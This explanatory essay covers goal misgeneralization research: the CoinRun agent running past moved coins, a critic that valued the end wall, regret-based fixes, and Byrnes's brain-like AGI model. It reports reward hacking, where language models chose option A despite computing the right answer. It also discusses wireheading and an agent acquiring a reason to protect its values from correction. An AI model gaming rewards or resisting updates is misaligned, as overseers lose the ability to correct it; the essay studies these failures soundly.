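# Goal misgeneralization experiments in deep reinforcement learning and what they predict for brain-like agents

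## Goal misgeneralization and brain-like agents: the definitions

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers tried to teach it with reward. The standard example comes from a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the character generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as well as before.

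A brain-like agent is a hypothetical AI system that would learn and make decisions roughly as a human brain does, according to one theory of how the brain works. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes describes that theory and the safety problems he expects from such an agent, including goal misgeneralization. The game-playing agents and the brain-like agent both use reinforcement learning, but they differ in most of what is built on it, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

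### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. The designers write the reward function, a rule that sets the reward for each event. In the coin game, the agent gets 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. Nobody tells the agent which way to run, so it tries different actions, and the training algorithm makes the ones that led to reward more likely.

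An agent's policy is the learned part that chooses its actions. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward a state (or, in agents that plan, a plan) will bring. A character one jump away from the coin and a character stuck at the start have both earned no reward, but a good value function gives the first character's position a higher number because its prospects are far better. When an agent has both parts, researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks implement both the policy and the value function.

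A distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent learns from, its training distribution, and those in which people later test or use it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created such shifts on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with program-generated levels. They arranged the training levels so that reward always or nearly always went along with something else, then broke that link in the test levels. Except in one experiment that mixed test-like levels into training, the agents never met the test conditions during training.

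The agents also didn't learn anything during the test. Their networks were frozen, so they kept the policy they had learned in training. An agent could run past a coin a thousand times and collect nothing without its policy changing.

### Wrong goal, no skill, or a bad score sheet

The reward function used in training is *R*, and the behavior it rewards, such as touching the coin, is the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case in which an agent gets low reward after a distribution shift because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, *R′*. Pursuing *R′* was compatible with scoring well in training, so *R′* must have been correlated with the intended objective there. A proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with the intended objective in training but can stop correlating with the reward later.

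The words "appears to optimize" need some discipline, because with enough ingenuity one can find a goal that fits any behavior at all, including the behavior of a broken program. The paper's formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The upper line treats the system as an agent with a goal. It runs over candidate goals *R*, weights each by its prior plausibility η, and uses the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would produce the trajectory. A common choice is to make this probability grow exponentially with the trajectory's reward under *R*. The lower line treats the system as a device and runs over fixed policies *d*, which need not pursue any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward on the test is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories.

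Langosco and colleagues tested this method on a grid with four possible moves, where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy reliably went to where the goal had been during training. The negative logarithm of the trajectory's probability (lower means a better explanation) was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, and the method assigned a 99.99 percent probability to the policy being a goal-directed agent. Another policy had memorized one route and moved at random when it started from a different square. Its values were 72 under the agent hypothesis and 69 under the device hypothesis, and the probability that it was a goal-directed agent was about 7 percent.

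The calculation works on a small board, but it requires a sensible prior over goals and a sum over all of them, which according to the paper quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the arcade games, the claim that an agent pursues a particular proxy therefore rests on observing its behavior and on follow-up tests that distinguish between rival descriptions. For example, an agent that runs to the end of a level may be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall there.

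Goal misgeneralization is distinct from two related failures, capability failure and specification gaming. In a capability failure, the agent falls into a pit or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one causes accidents. In specification gaming, an agent scores well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent scored points by driving its boat in circles instead of following the course.

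The two failures differ in how much reward the agent gets. The boat's score was high, but the coin-runner's score is low on the test levels, so a designer looking at scores alone would notice only the coin-runner's failure. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because a designer can also write a proxy into the reward function by mistake, and that proxy may also work in training and fail afterwards.

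Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and simply breaks. There must also be a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training and diverges from it later. Most interesting tasks meet both conditions, but the conditions do not determine which goal the agent learns. That depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, which are their built-in tendencies to learn some patterns over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features than the intended objective or gives reward more often. If the coin lies at the right-hand end of every training level, for example, the rewards are consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". Learning to reach the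 end counts as misgeneralization only because the designers intended the agent to reach the coin.

### The brain-like agent

Byrnes thinks the brain is a model-based reinforcement learner of a kind that engineers have not yet invented. "Model-based" means that the agent learns and continually revises a model of how things are and what follows from what, called a world model, and uses it to consider what would happen before it acts.

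The reward function is the fixed part. In Byrnes's account, the human reward function consists of innate drives, centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He holds that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these drives. In an AI built on the same plan, the programmers could write any reward function they liked into the source code, but he thinks nobody yet knows what to write.

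Everything else starts out untrained. The world model comes to consist of concepts, which are learned variables that each stand for a kind of thing, event or property. No programmer labels them. The value function learns which concepts, and which plans built from them, tend to lead to reward. Byrnes calls the resulting score valence, meaning how good or bad a thought or plan seems to the agent. Roughly, the agent makes a decision by assembling a possible plan from its concepts and scoring it with the value function. It drops the plan if the score is poor; otherwise it keeps the plan in mind, elaborates it and eventually acts on it.

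The agent cannot query its reward function about a plan it has not carried out, so it has to judge the plan by its learned value function. Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the agent learns about its reward function only by seeing it in operation, just as a person may expect to be bored by a film the second time and then find it better than the first time.

It also matters that the brain-like agent's parts are separate. Its programmers write the planning procedure, and its world model and value function are distinct structures. Byrnes remarks that one could point to each of these two structures in the computer's memory, even if nobody could read what it contained. In an agent without a built-in world model, such as the Procgen players, something like planning might or might not arise inside the policy network.

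The coin problem also arises in the value function. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), the tenth post of his series, Byrnes observes that many value functions fit any given history of rewards but differ outside it. If an agent has lost reward each time its trainers caught it lying, "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" both fit that history. An intelligent agent's new ideas make the problem worse. Its value function can evaluate a plan unlike any it has tried only by matching parts of the plan to parts of earlier thoughts that were rewarded or punished, so its estimates are least reliable for the agent's most inventive plans.

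Byrnes does not count today's large language models as brain-like agents. He attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitating human text, and he warns against drawing conclusions about a different class of algorithm from their behavior, good or bad.

### Beliefs and desires learn separately

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes two learning algorithms that would run continuously and in parallel in such an agent. One revises beliefs by using sensory evidence to improve the world model, and it also finds good plans given the agent's current beliefs and desires. The other revises desires by comparing the value function's prediction with the actual reward and adjusting the value function.

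His example of a change in belief is learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. This updates the person's world model but not what they want. A desire changes when someone tries a new activity, finds it very pleasant, and then wants to do it again. Desires can also fade, as when a depressed person stops enjoying an old pastime and no longer wants to do it. New beliefs can still change what an agent does, because its decisions depend on what it expects to happen as well as what it likes. Someone who planned to visit Uganda's capital but had the wrong city in mind will book a different flight once they learn it is Kampala.

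In its simplest form the change to the value function, or value update, is

V becomes V + a(r − V)

where V is the value the agent currently attaches to something, r is the reward that actually follows, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose V starts at 0, the event pays 10, and a is 0.5. After one experience V is 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and it creeps up towards 10. If the payments stop, the same rule brings V down from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5. The fuller version, temporal-difference learning, replaces r with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state that comes next, so that value can spread backwards from the coin to the steps that lead to it. Byrnes supposes that the brain uses this or something similar.

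Even in the short formula, learning stops once V equals r, because the bracket is then zero, however V came to be right. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* calls this "finders keepers", giving the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals predict it equally well, but no prediction error remains, so those signals don't become appealing in themselves. A proxy goal learned early can persist in the same way if it predicts the reward perfectly.

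If the reward function depends only on what happens outside the agent's head, as nearly all reward functions in the field do, the agent also has to carry out a bad plan before its estimate can be corrected. Merely contemplating the plan produces no reward with which to update the estimate.

When a reward arrives, an agent may have several concepts in mind, and credit assignment determines which of them gains the value V. Byrnes illustrates how this can go wrong with twins, Tessa and Jessa. Someone whom Tessa has punched in the stomach will be skittish around Tessa, but if he mistook her for Jessa, he will be skittish around Jessa. Superstitions are another of his examples. Credit can only go to concepts that the world model already contains, and early in training it contains none, so the concept that the designers want the agent to value may not yet exist when the first rewards arrive.

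Byrnes uses the desire-learning algorithm to distinguish the two failures described above in a different way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, goal misgeneralization is what goes wrong when desires fail to update, and specification gaming is what goes wrong when they do update and the updates make things worse. This distinction is looser than the one based on test scores, but it shows why further learning may not fix the problem. An agent that had come to value the end of the level could unlearn that desire through more updates, but the same updates would move its desires towards whatever the reward function actually rewards, including loopholes. One could try to block the updates in selected situations, but that would cause other problems.

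### Two meanings of "inner alignment"

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes divides the task of giving an agent the right motivation into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the reward function agrees with the designers' intentions. Inner alignment means that the value function agrees with the reward function, so when the agent thinks of a plan, the plan's valence should match the reward that carrying it out would bring. Byrnes notes that the literature also calls outer alignment failures "specification gaming" and inner alignment failures "goal misgeneralization".

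The terms originally had a different meaning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced them and compared training to evolution. Training searches for a network that scores well, and it may find one that runs its own search for outcomes that rank highly by some internal standard, much as evolution produced human beings. In this original sense, inner alignment means that the network's internal standard matches its training objective.

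In Byrnes's version, programmers write the learning algorithms and the reward function by hand, so neither has to evolve. These correspond to what the genome supplies in a person, and training corresponds to the learning a person does in one lifetime.

The two meanings classify a familiar example differently. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people care more about food and love. In the original sense, this is a textbook failure of inner alignment. In Byrnes's sense, it is a failure of outer alignment, with evolution as the designer, because the liking for food is part of the reward function. An inner alignment failure would be a person whose learned desires conflict with his innate drives, such as someone who avoids cigarettes because he knows he might come to crave them.

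The Procgen agents do not quite fit either meaning. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate a learned search process and that goal misgeneralization can happen without one. Their agents have a hand-written reward function and a learned critic, as in Byrnes's scheme, but goal misgeneralization is defined by what the actor does, whereas Byrnes's inner alignment concerns the critic.

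An agent whose value function agrees with its reward function can still be unsafe. Byrnes points out that a perfectly accurate value function would give a very high score to the plan of seizing control of the reward signal and setting it to the maximum, which the literature calls wireheading. An update that moves the value function toward that score improves inner alignment by his definition, but he does not want it. He proposes judging an update by whether it brings the agent's evaluation of plans closer to what the designers intended.

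### A learned goal is not a reward function

One of its authors raised a weakness of the definition by *R′* in a forum discussion. A reward function maps states and actions in the training environment to a number. An agent's goal may be a different type of thing, because the agent may model a world much larger than that environment. Extending the reward function to situations outside training is also dubious. That author knew of no alternative definition without comparable flaws.

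The objection barely affects the coin-runner. Its policy maps screen images to moves, and the test levels contain the same walls, enemies and coins as the training levels. A reward function over positions in a level describes its behavior well enough and seems to leave out very little about its goal.

An agent with a world model is different because its values attach to concepts, which can refer to things outside the training environment. A concept can refer to a place the agent has never seen, to the agent's own values, or to something that doesn't exist. Byrnes mentions a believer who wants to get into heaven and then concludes that there is no heaven. It is unclear what pursuing the old goal would now involve, even though no reward function has changed. A desire may also have no visible effect on behavior for years. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the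 example of his own wish to visit Paris, where he has never been, so an observer could not have inferred the wish from his travels.

So a definition based on what an agent appears to optimize misses more as the agent's world model grows. But in the brain-like design, desires are working parts of the agent with their own structure, so researchers can at least ask directly which concepts have positive valence and whether the plans the agent favors as a result would bring reward. Answering these questions would require tools for reading the agent's concepts.

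### What changes between the two kinds of agent

No brain-like agent of this kind exists, and Byrnes describes its algorithm as not yet invented. Game-playing programs that plan with a learned model, such as MuZero, are related to it, but the only complete example he has is the human brain, and his account of the brain is one hypothesis. Any claim about how a given training history would affect such an agent is therefore a prediction from a design that nobody has built. How strongly an arcade experiment supports that prediction depends on where the goal is stored, whether the agent checks its plans against the goal, and whether the goal keeps changing.

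A Procgen agent has no component designed to hold a goal, so whatever goal it has is somewhere in the weights of its policy network, mixed in with the skill of jumping over things. In a brain-like agent, the goal is in the value function, which attaches value to concepts, and the skills and facts are mostly stored elsewhere. Such an agent could come to prefer the right-hand end of the level only if it had some concept that picked out that end, and it could come to value the coin only once it had a concept of coins.

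A Procgen policy picks its next move from the screen, and the critic plays no part in the choice once training is over. The brain-like agent scores a plan before acting on it. This could help, since a sound value can stop a bad habit before it does harm. But a wrong value can also lead the agent into long, original plans that no one saw in training.

The frozen agent keeps its goal forever, while the brain-like agent learns continually, so its values keep changing after deployment. If it expected a reward of 10 at the end of the level and got 0, it would value that place less, and if this happened enough times it might start looking for the coin. For that to happen, the agent has to go there, the damage from going there has to be reversible, and the agent has to attribute the missing reward to the right concept. It must also have no reason to protect its current values. Byrnes thinks a capable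 agent is likely to acquire such a reason by default, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps it. Early in training the agent is too incompetent to interfere with its own updates. Later it may be able to, and by then it matters a good deal which goal it has learned.

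## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a game in the Procgen suite. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues first reported their CoinRun experiments in a 2021 preprint, where they described the result as an "objective robustness failure". They presented the revised paper in 2022 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

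### Training and test

During training, the coin always sat at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent was a neural network that chose each move from the pixels of a single frame, with no memory of earlier frames.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard way to train an actor with the help of a critic. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, so a lucky streak can't overturn what the agent has already learned. A training run covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of play, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

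The trained agent handled these levels competently. When the researchers put the coin in a random spot that the character could reach, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The same thing happened across several training runs with different random seeds, and with a CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published.

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure in the same game. Changing the contrast of the image corrupted what the agent saw, and its skill failed, whereas moving the coin left the skill intact.

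### The invisible coin

An agent that runs to the right through every level will bump into some coins by accident, so picking up a coin is weak evidence that the agent was heading for it. The researchers therefore measured how often an agent would have passed through the coin's position if the coin had been invisible. An agent that ignores coins should collect them at that rate.

"Ignores the coin" is a good summary of the CoinRun agent's behavior, but it is slightly too strong. Even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, the agent missed it less often than the baseline predicts. The paper reports this gap but doesn't explain it. The obvious candidate, though the data are limited, is a weak leftover response to the coin. A coin was there every time the agent earned its 10 points, so training may have strengthened a slight tendency to approach one. Another possibility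 is that a coin in the middle of a level is unfamiliar. If it makes the agent hesitate or jump around nearby, the agent will hit it more often without heading for it. Collection rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the end of the level won

CoinRun meets both of the paper's conditions for goal misgeneralization, because its levels are varied and moving right correlated perfectly with the reward until the coin was moved. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training, since whatever it was pursuing must have correlated with the reward for it to score well.

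Reaching the coin would have fit the training rewards just as well as moving right, so something else must have favored moving right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor a proxy when its features are simpler and its rewards more frequent than those of the intended goal, and moving right arguably had both advantages.

In 2021 the team guessed that the agent learned to head right, rather than toward the coin, because heading right is such a simple pattern of movement. The network can do it by favoring one direction in nearly every frame, whereas heading for the coin requires finding a small object anywhere on the screen and working out how to get there.

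The coin appears once per level, while the character can move right almost all the time. The game gave no points for moving right, but a critic that has learned to predict the coin further right will raise its estimates as the character advances. The paper cites older work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they are trained on a proxy for it. A limited learner can therefore benefit from a shortcut, as long as the shortcut stays correlated with the reward.

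The experiment didn't test either explanation separately. It establishes that the rightward policy won, and the reasons are still the researchers' expectations.

### Why 100,000 levels didn't help

Procgen's designers generate levels by program so that agents will learn skills that transfer to new levels. In CoinRun, this variety doesn't teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end both score 10 in every training level they complete, so they are still tied after 100,000 levels. Each extra level gives the agent practice with new walls and enemies, but the coin is still at the end.

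The 2021 preprint compares this problem to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, but watching the agent in an environment that works differently can narrow them down. The CoinRun agent had a similar problem with its own reward. Only a level with the coin and the end in different places could have shown whether the reward came from getting the coin or from reaching the end.

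Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When just 2 percent of the training levels were of this kind, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test. One reader of the preprint estimated from its plot that the failure rate fell to about a third. Larger shares helped more. The team separately tracked how often the agents died or got stuck, so that they wouldn't mistake clumsiness for a different goal.

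### How small a share is enough?

Langosco and colleagues tried no share between 0 and 2 percent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a very small share may fail. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the reward so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

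average loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

In practice, training stops short of the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at one that always pursues the proxy. When α is 2 percent, such a policy gives up at most 2 percent of the maximum reward, and in CoinRun it would give up less because it picks up some coins by accident. The theorem proves that training could end with this policy, but whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

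The paper then tests the idea in three small maze tasks modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues, with α ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under ordinary training, agents in two of the tasks kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training, while 1 percent was enough in the third. The 2 percent result therefore applies to CoinRun and that training setup, and other tasks may need several times as much.

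Abdel Sadek and colleagues also propose a way to give rare levels more weight in training. The method uses regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so a second program that searches for high-regret levels will keep returning them to training. In one maze task, every version of this method worked when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent.

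The strongest version could also edit levels, and it calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every share above zero the researchers tried. But when it had to estimate the best score from play, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task. The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. That may be optimistic, since designers are most likely to write the reward function badly for rare and strange situations.

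Varied training remains a standard remedy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the potentially promising ways to address misalignment at its root. Other methods aim to identify which feature the designers meant. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, reports that one of these methods solves the CoinRun problem.

### Moving right, reaching the wall, finishing the level

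The 2021 preprint claimed only that such failures exist. It didn't claim to prove that they will occur in the systems people care about. The experiment has nonetheless become the usual illustration, and Bengio and colleagues still use it to explain goal misgeneralization in 2026. In their telling, the agent went to the coin's original location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues describe it as "move right", and their follow-up tests favored that over "move to the wall". (They tested the value function separately, and it had learned something different from the policy.)

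For an agent that maps images to moves, these descriptions differ only in unusual levels. A brain-like agent would have a separate concept for each, and which one it came to value would matter a lot.

The reward is just as ambiguous for a brain-like agent. When the 10 points arrive, the character touches the coin, stands beside the wall, is further right than ever before in that level, and finishes the level. Any of these concepts could get the credit. A world model helps somewhat, because an agent that predicts what will appear on the screen probably needs a concept of coins. But the agent has never reached the end of a level without a coin there, so even with a world model it can't tell whether the coin or the wall ends the level.

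The policy's tendency to move right may not carry over to a planning agent. A policy network can favor moving right without representing anything that lies to the right. A planning agent moves right as part of a plan that scores well because it contains something the agent values, such as finishing the level. But temporal-difference learning also gives value to the steps before a reward, so the concept of "going right" might gain some value of its own. Even then, the agent could weigh it against other things before acting.

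Suppose one planning agent values reaching the wall, another values finishing the level, and both believe that touching a coin ends the level. They would behave identically in training. If the coin were moved halfway along the level, the first agent should steer around it, because touching it would end the level before the agent reached the wall. The second should grab it as the quickest way to finish. The second agent would get a perfect score on the test that the real CoinRun agent failed, and its designers might well conclude that it had learned to want coins. They would discover their mistake only by testing it in a game with another way to finish a level.

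A planning agent might do better or worse than the CoinRun agent when the coin is moved, and a good score would be weaker evidence about its goal. To identify that goal, researchers would have to move several things at once or examine the agent's concepts directly.

### How many distinguishing levels would a learning agent need?

A brain-like agent would keep learning while in use, so the 2 percent result might seem to suggest that a little contrary experience would soon correct it.

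But 2 percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, which would account for about 4 million of the 200 million training steps if they got an average amount of play. In some of them the coin must have been on the character's way to the end of the level, so they taught the agent little about the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the end. The agent also met these levels during training, while a deployed agent would meet them after its goal had already formed. So we can't infer from the share of training levels how many experiences of this kind the deployed agent would need.

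The value-update rule roughly explains why the number can matter more than the share. Suppose the agent predicts reward by adding up the values of the concepts present, its learning rate is 0.5, and training has left the wall worth 8 and the coin worth 2. The two values add up to the usual reward of 10, so there is no prediction error and neither value changes.

In the first distinguishing level, the agent reaches a wall with no coin. It expects 8 and gets 0, so the wall's value drops to 4. In the next ordinary level, the agent expects 6 from the wall and coin together and gets 10. The wall and coin each gain half of the error of 4, which brings the wall to 6 and the coin to 4. These values add up to 10, so any number of further ordinary levels would leave them unchanged. After a second distinguishing level and another ordinary one, the wall is at 4.5 and the coin is at 5.5, so the agent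 now values the coin more than the wall.

In this toy calculation, the learner needs two distinguishing levels to change its preference, however rare those levels are. With a smaller learning rate, it would need more. Deep networks usually learn in very small steps, which is one reason their training takes so long. People can learn much faster, as when the man in Byrnes's example becomes wary of Tessa after a single punch.

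The calculation also assumes that the agent gets the right experiences. Reaching a wall with no coin lowers the value the agent assigns to walls, but it doesn't teach the agent what is rewarded instead. If training had assigned all the credit to the wall, and the agent never saw another ordinary level, it could learn that walls are worthless and still have no reason to go to a coin. It would have to touch one by accident to learn that coins are rewarded. The invisible-coin baseline measures roughly how often that would happen to an agent that doesn't care about coins. An agent that steers around coins to reach the wall would learn about them even more slowly.

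Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice math questions whose correct answer was always option A. As in CoinRun, the reward was correct every time, but solving the problem and choosing A earned the same amount. On test questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B scored 31 percent, down from 82, and chose A 94 percent of the time. Some models worked out the correct number and then picked A anyway. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut.

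Mishra and colleagues then gave the affected models 200 more training steps with the answers shuffled. The correct answer was now usually something other than A, a far larger share than 2 percent. Some models recovered almost completely on math, while others kept some of their bias toward A. Recovery was worse outside math. On 50 questions from subjects such as biology and management, two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent for versions of that model trained on shuffled answers from the start. Fifty questions is a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

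These models aren't brain-like agents, and the evidence from game-playing agents is still limited. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how successive training stages shape an agent's behavior in new environments. In a brain-like agent, a correction might apply more widely, because the agent attaches value to concepts it can use in many situations. If it learned in one game that reaching the end is worthless, it would apply that lesson to every situation it thinks of as reaching the end. But it might attach the lower value to a narrower concept, such as "the end of a level in this game", and still want to reach the end everywhere else.

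## The CoinRun critic: a value function that learned a different proxy from the policy

The CoinRun agent's policy runs to the right. Training also gave the agent a critic, and watching the agent play doesn't show what the critic learned. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the CoinRun work, described only what the agents did. In the 2022 version, the team added two tests of the critic and found that it had learned a different proxy from the policy's.

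### What the critic valued

In the first test, the researchers took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average output. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic therefore gave a high estimate to the end of a level even when there was no coin there. This is clearly a mistake, and it is the main evidence that the critic misjudged value. The critic also gave no extra value to coins earlier in the level, but this is harder to judge because a PPO critic predicts the reward that the current policy will collect. This policy often runs past coins, so a coin in the middle of a level is worth less than the full 10 points under it.

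The researchers calculated how much the critic's value estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly, to see which parts of the image mattered. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They relied only on the size of each effect because its direction often made little sense (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate). They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

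This is compatible with the result from the 950 images. Changing a few pixels slightly is different from removing a coin, and small effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

### Through the wall

An ordinary end wall stops the character, so an agent whose goal is the wall and an agent that only moves right finish in the same place. For the second test, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the policy had pursued what the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it.

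The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. In the episode the paper shows as typical, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training, but the agent kept going. If the 114 cases were independent, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 percent.

Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the policy learned to move right instead of to reach the wall. The researchers attribute this mismatch to different inductive biases in the critic and the policy, and note that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

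No training episode had continued beyond the wall, so that area was new to the critic as well. Its lower value estimates there may reflect unfamiliarity more than a learned association between walls and high value. In either case, the policy kept going despite the drop in estimated value, which is good evidence that the policy and the critic had diverged.

### Why a policy can part from its critic

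PPO uses the critic during training to grade the policy's moves. In its simplest form, the grade for one move, called the advantage, is

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward on that step, V(s) is the critic's estimate before the move, and V(s′) is its estimate afterwards. The discount factor γ, which was 0.999 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. If the advantage is positive, training makes the move more likely in similar situations. PPO usually combines these grades over several steps, but the principle is the same.

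If the critic's estimate rises from 6 to 7 after a step to the right, and the step earns no reward, the advantage is about 1, so training strengthens the tendency to step right. This happens repeatedly in the training levels because the estimate generally rises on the way to the coin. Training neither encourages nor discourages walking through the end wall, because the wall is solid and touching the coin ends the level.

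If passing through the wall lowered the estimate from 9 to 5, the advantage would be about −4, and further training would make that step less likely. But the researchers tested a frozen agent. On each frame, the image goes through a convolutional network that the actor and critic share, then through separate layers for each, of which only the actor's determine the move.

The actor and critic also need different information. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 10-point coin is worth about 9 points when it is 100 steps away and about 6 when it is 500 steps away. The actor can move right in both situations, but an accurate critic has to assign them different values.

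*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but had larger errors in their value predictions at the end of training. The paper's hypothesis is that when the actor and critic share a network, very accurate value predictions come from relying on spurious correlations in the training levels. If so, a critic that predicts its training rewards well may have learned the wrong features.

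*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the actor and critic specialize differently on Procgen when each has its own network. The actor's representations came to hold more information about which action leads from one moment to the next and less about how successive moments resemble each other, while the critic's changed in the opposite way. The paper measured information rather than goals, so it can't explain the wall result, but its findings make the split between the CoinRun actor and critic less surprising.

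### When the value function chooses the plan

A brain-like agent uses its value function every time it considers a plan. If such an agent had the CoinRun critic's values and came to a permeable wall, it could imagine staying beside the wall or passing through it, and its value function would give staying the higher score. The agent should therefore stop beside the wall, and the mismatch in the second test should mostly disappear.

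Some of the mismatch might survive in a brain-like agent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes allows that such an agent may rely partly on learned habits, which store the regular results of planning so that it needn't repeat the work. A habit of running right could take the agent through the wall before it had considered stopping. The value function may also be inconsistent. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes expects that an agent will sometimes find the same course of action appealing or unappealing depending on how it thinks about it.

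The critic's own error is a bigger problem, because planning does not remove it. The high value the critic gave to an empty wall had no influence on the PPO agent's test runs. A planning agent would use that value to choose where to go and its world model to get there, so better planning would make it reach the wrong place more reliably.

This critic also fails the inner alignment test in Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem*, because it predicts a high reward for a plan that ends at an empty wall, when the true reward is zero.

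The test with 950 images is therefore more relevant to a brain-like agent than the permeable wall, though the wall is the more striking demonstration. Researchers could in principle run a similar test on such an agent by giving it plans with and without a coin and reading off their valence. But they would have to know what to vary, which was easier in CoinRun because the wall was an obvious candidate.

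### How the wall could get the credit

Byrnes gives two related reasons a value function can end up like this: ambiguous rewards and faulty credit assignment. His most extreme example of ambiguity is a value function that assigns high value to receiving reward itself, which fits every possible reward history.

Credit goes to the right concept only if the agent has correctly modeled what caused the reward. Ambiguous rewards or the lack of a suitable concept can prevent this. The procedure that assigns credit can't correct a wrong model, because it doesn't understand the world. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes it as editing the agent's desires by simple rules of thumb. For example, when a reward is larger than predicted, it might just raise the value of whatever the agent is thinking about then. At the end of a CoinRun level, that could be the coin, the wall,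 or both.

How the credit divides may then depend on which concept gains value faster. Byrnes suggests there may be a bias toward simple functions of what the agent senses over more abstract concepts. Animals certainly have some biases in what they learn to associate. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before an illness, and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they don't readily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with illness. In CoinRun, a large wall might be easier to learn about than a small coin.

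In this made-up example, the coin and the wall always occur together in training, with a reward of 10. Both start with a value of 0, and the agent predicts the reward by adding their values. After each visit, the wall's value changes by 0.3 times the prediction error and the coin's by 0.1 times, so the agent learns the wall's value three times as fast.

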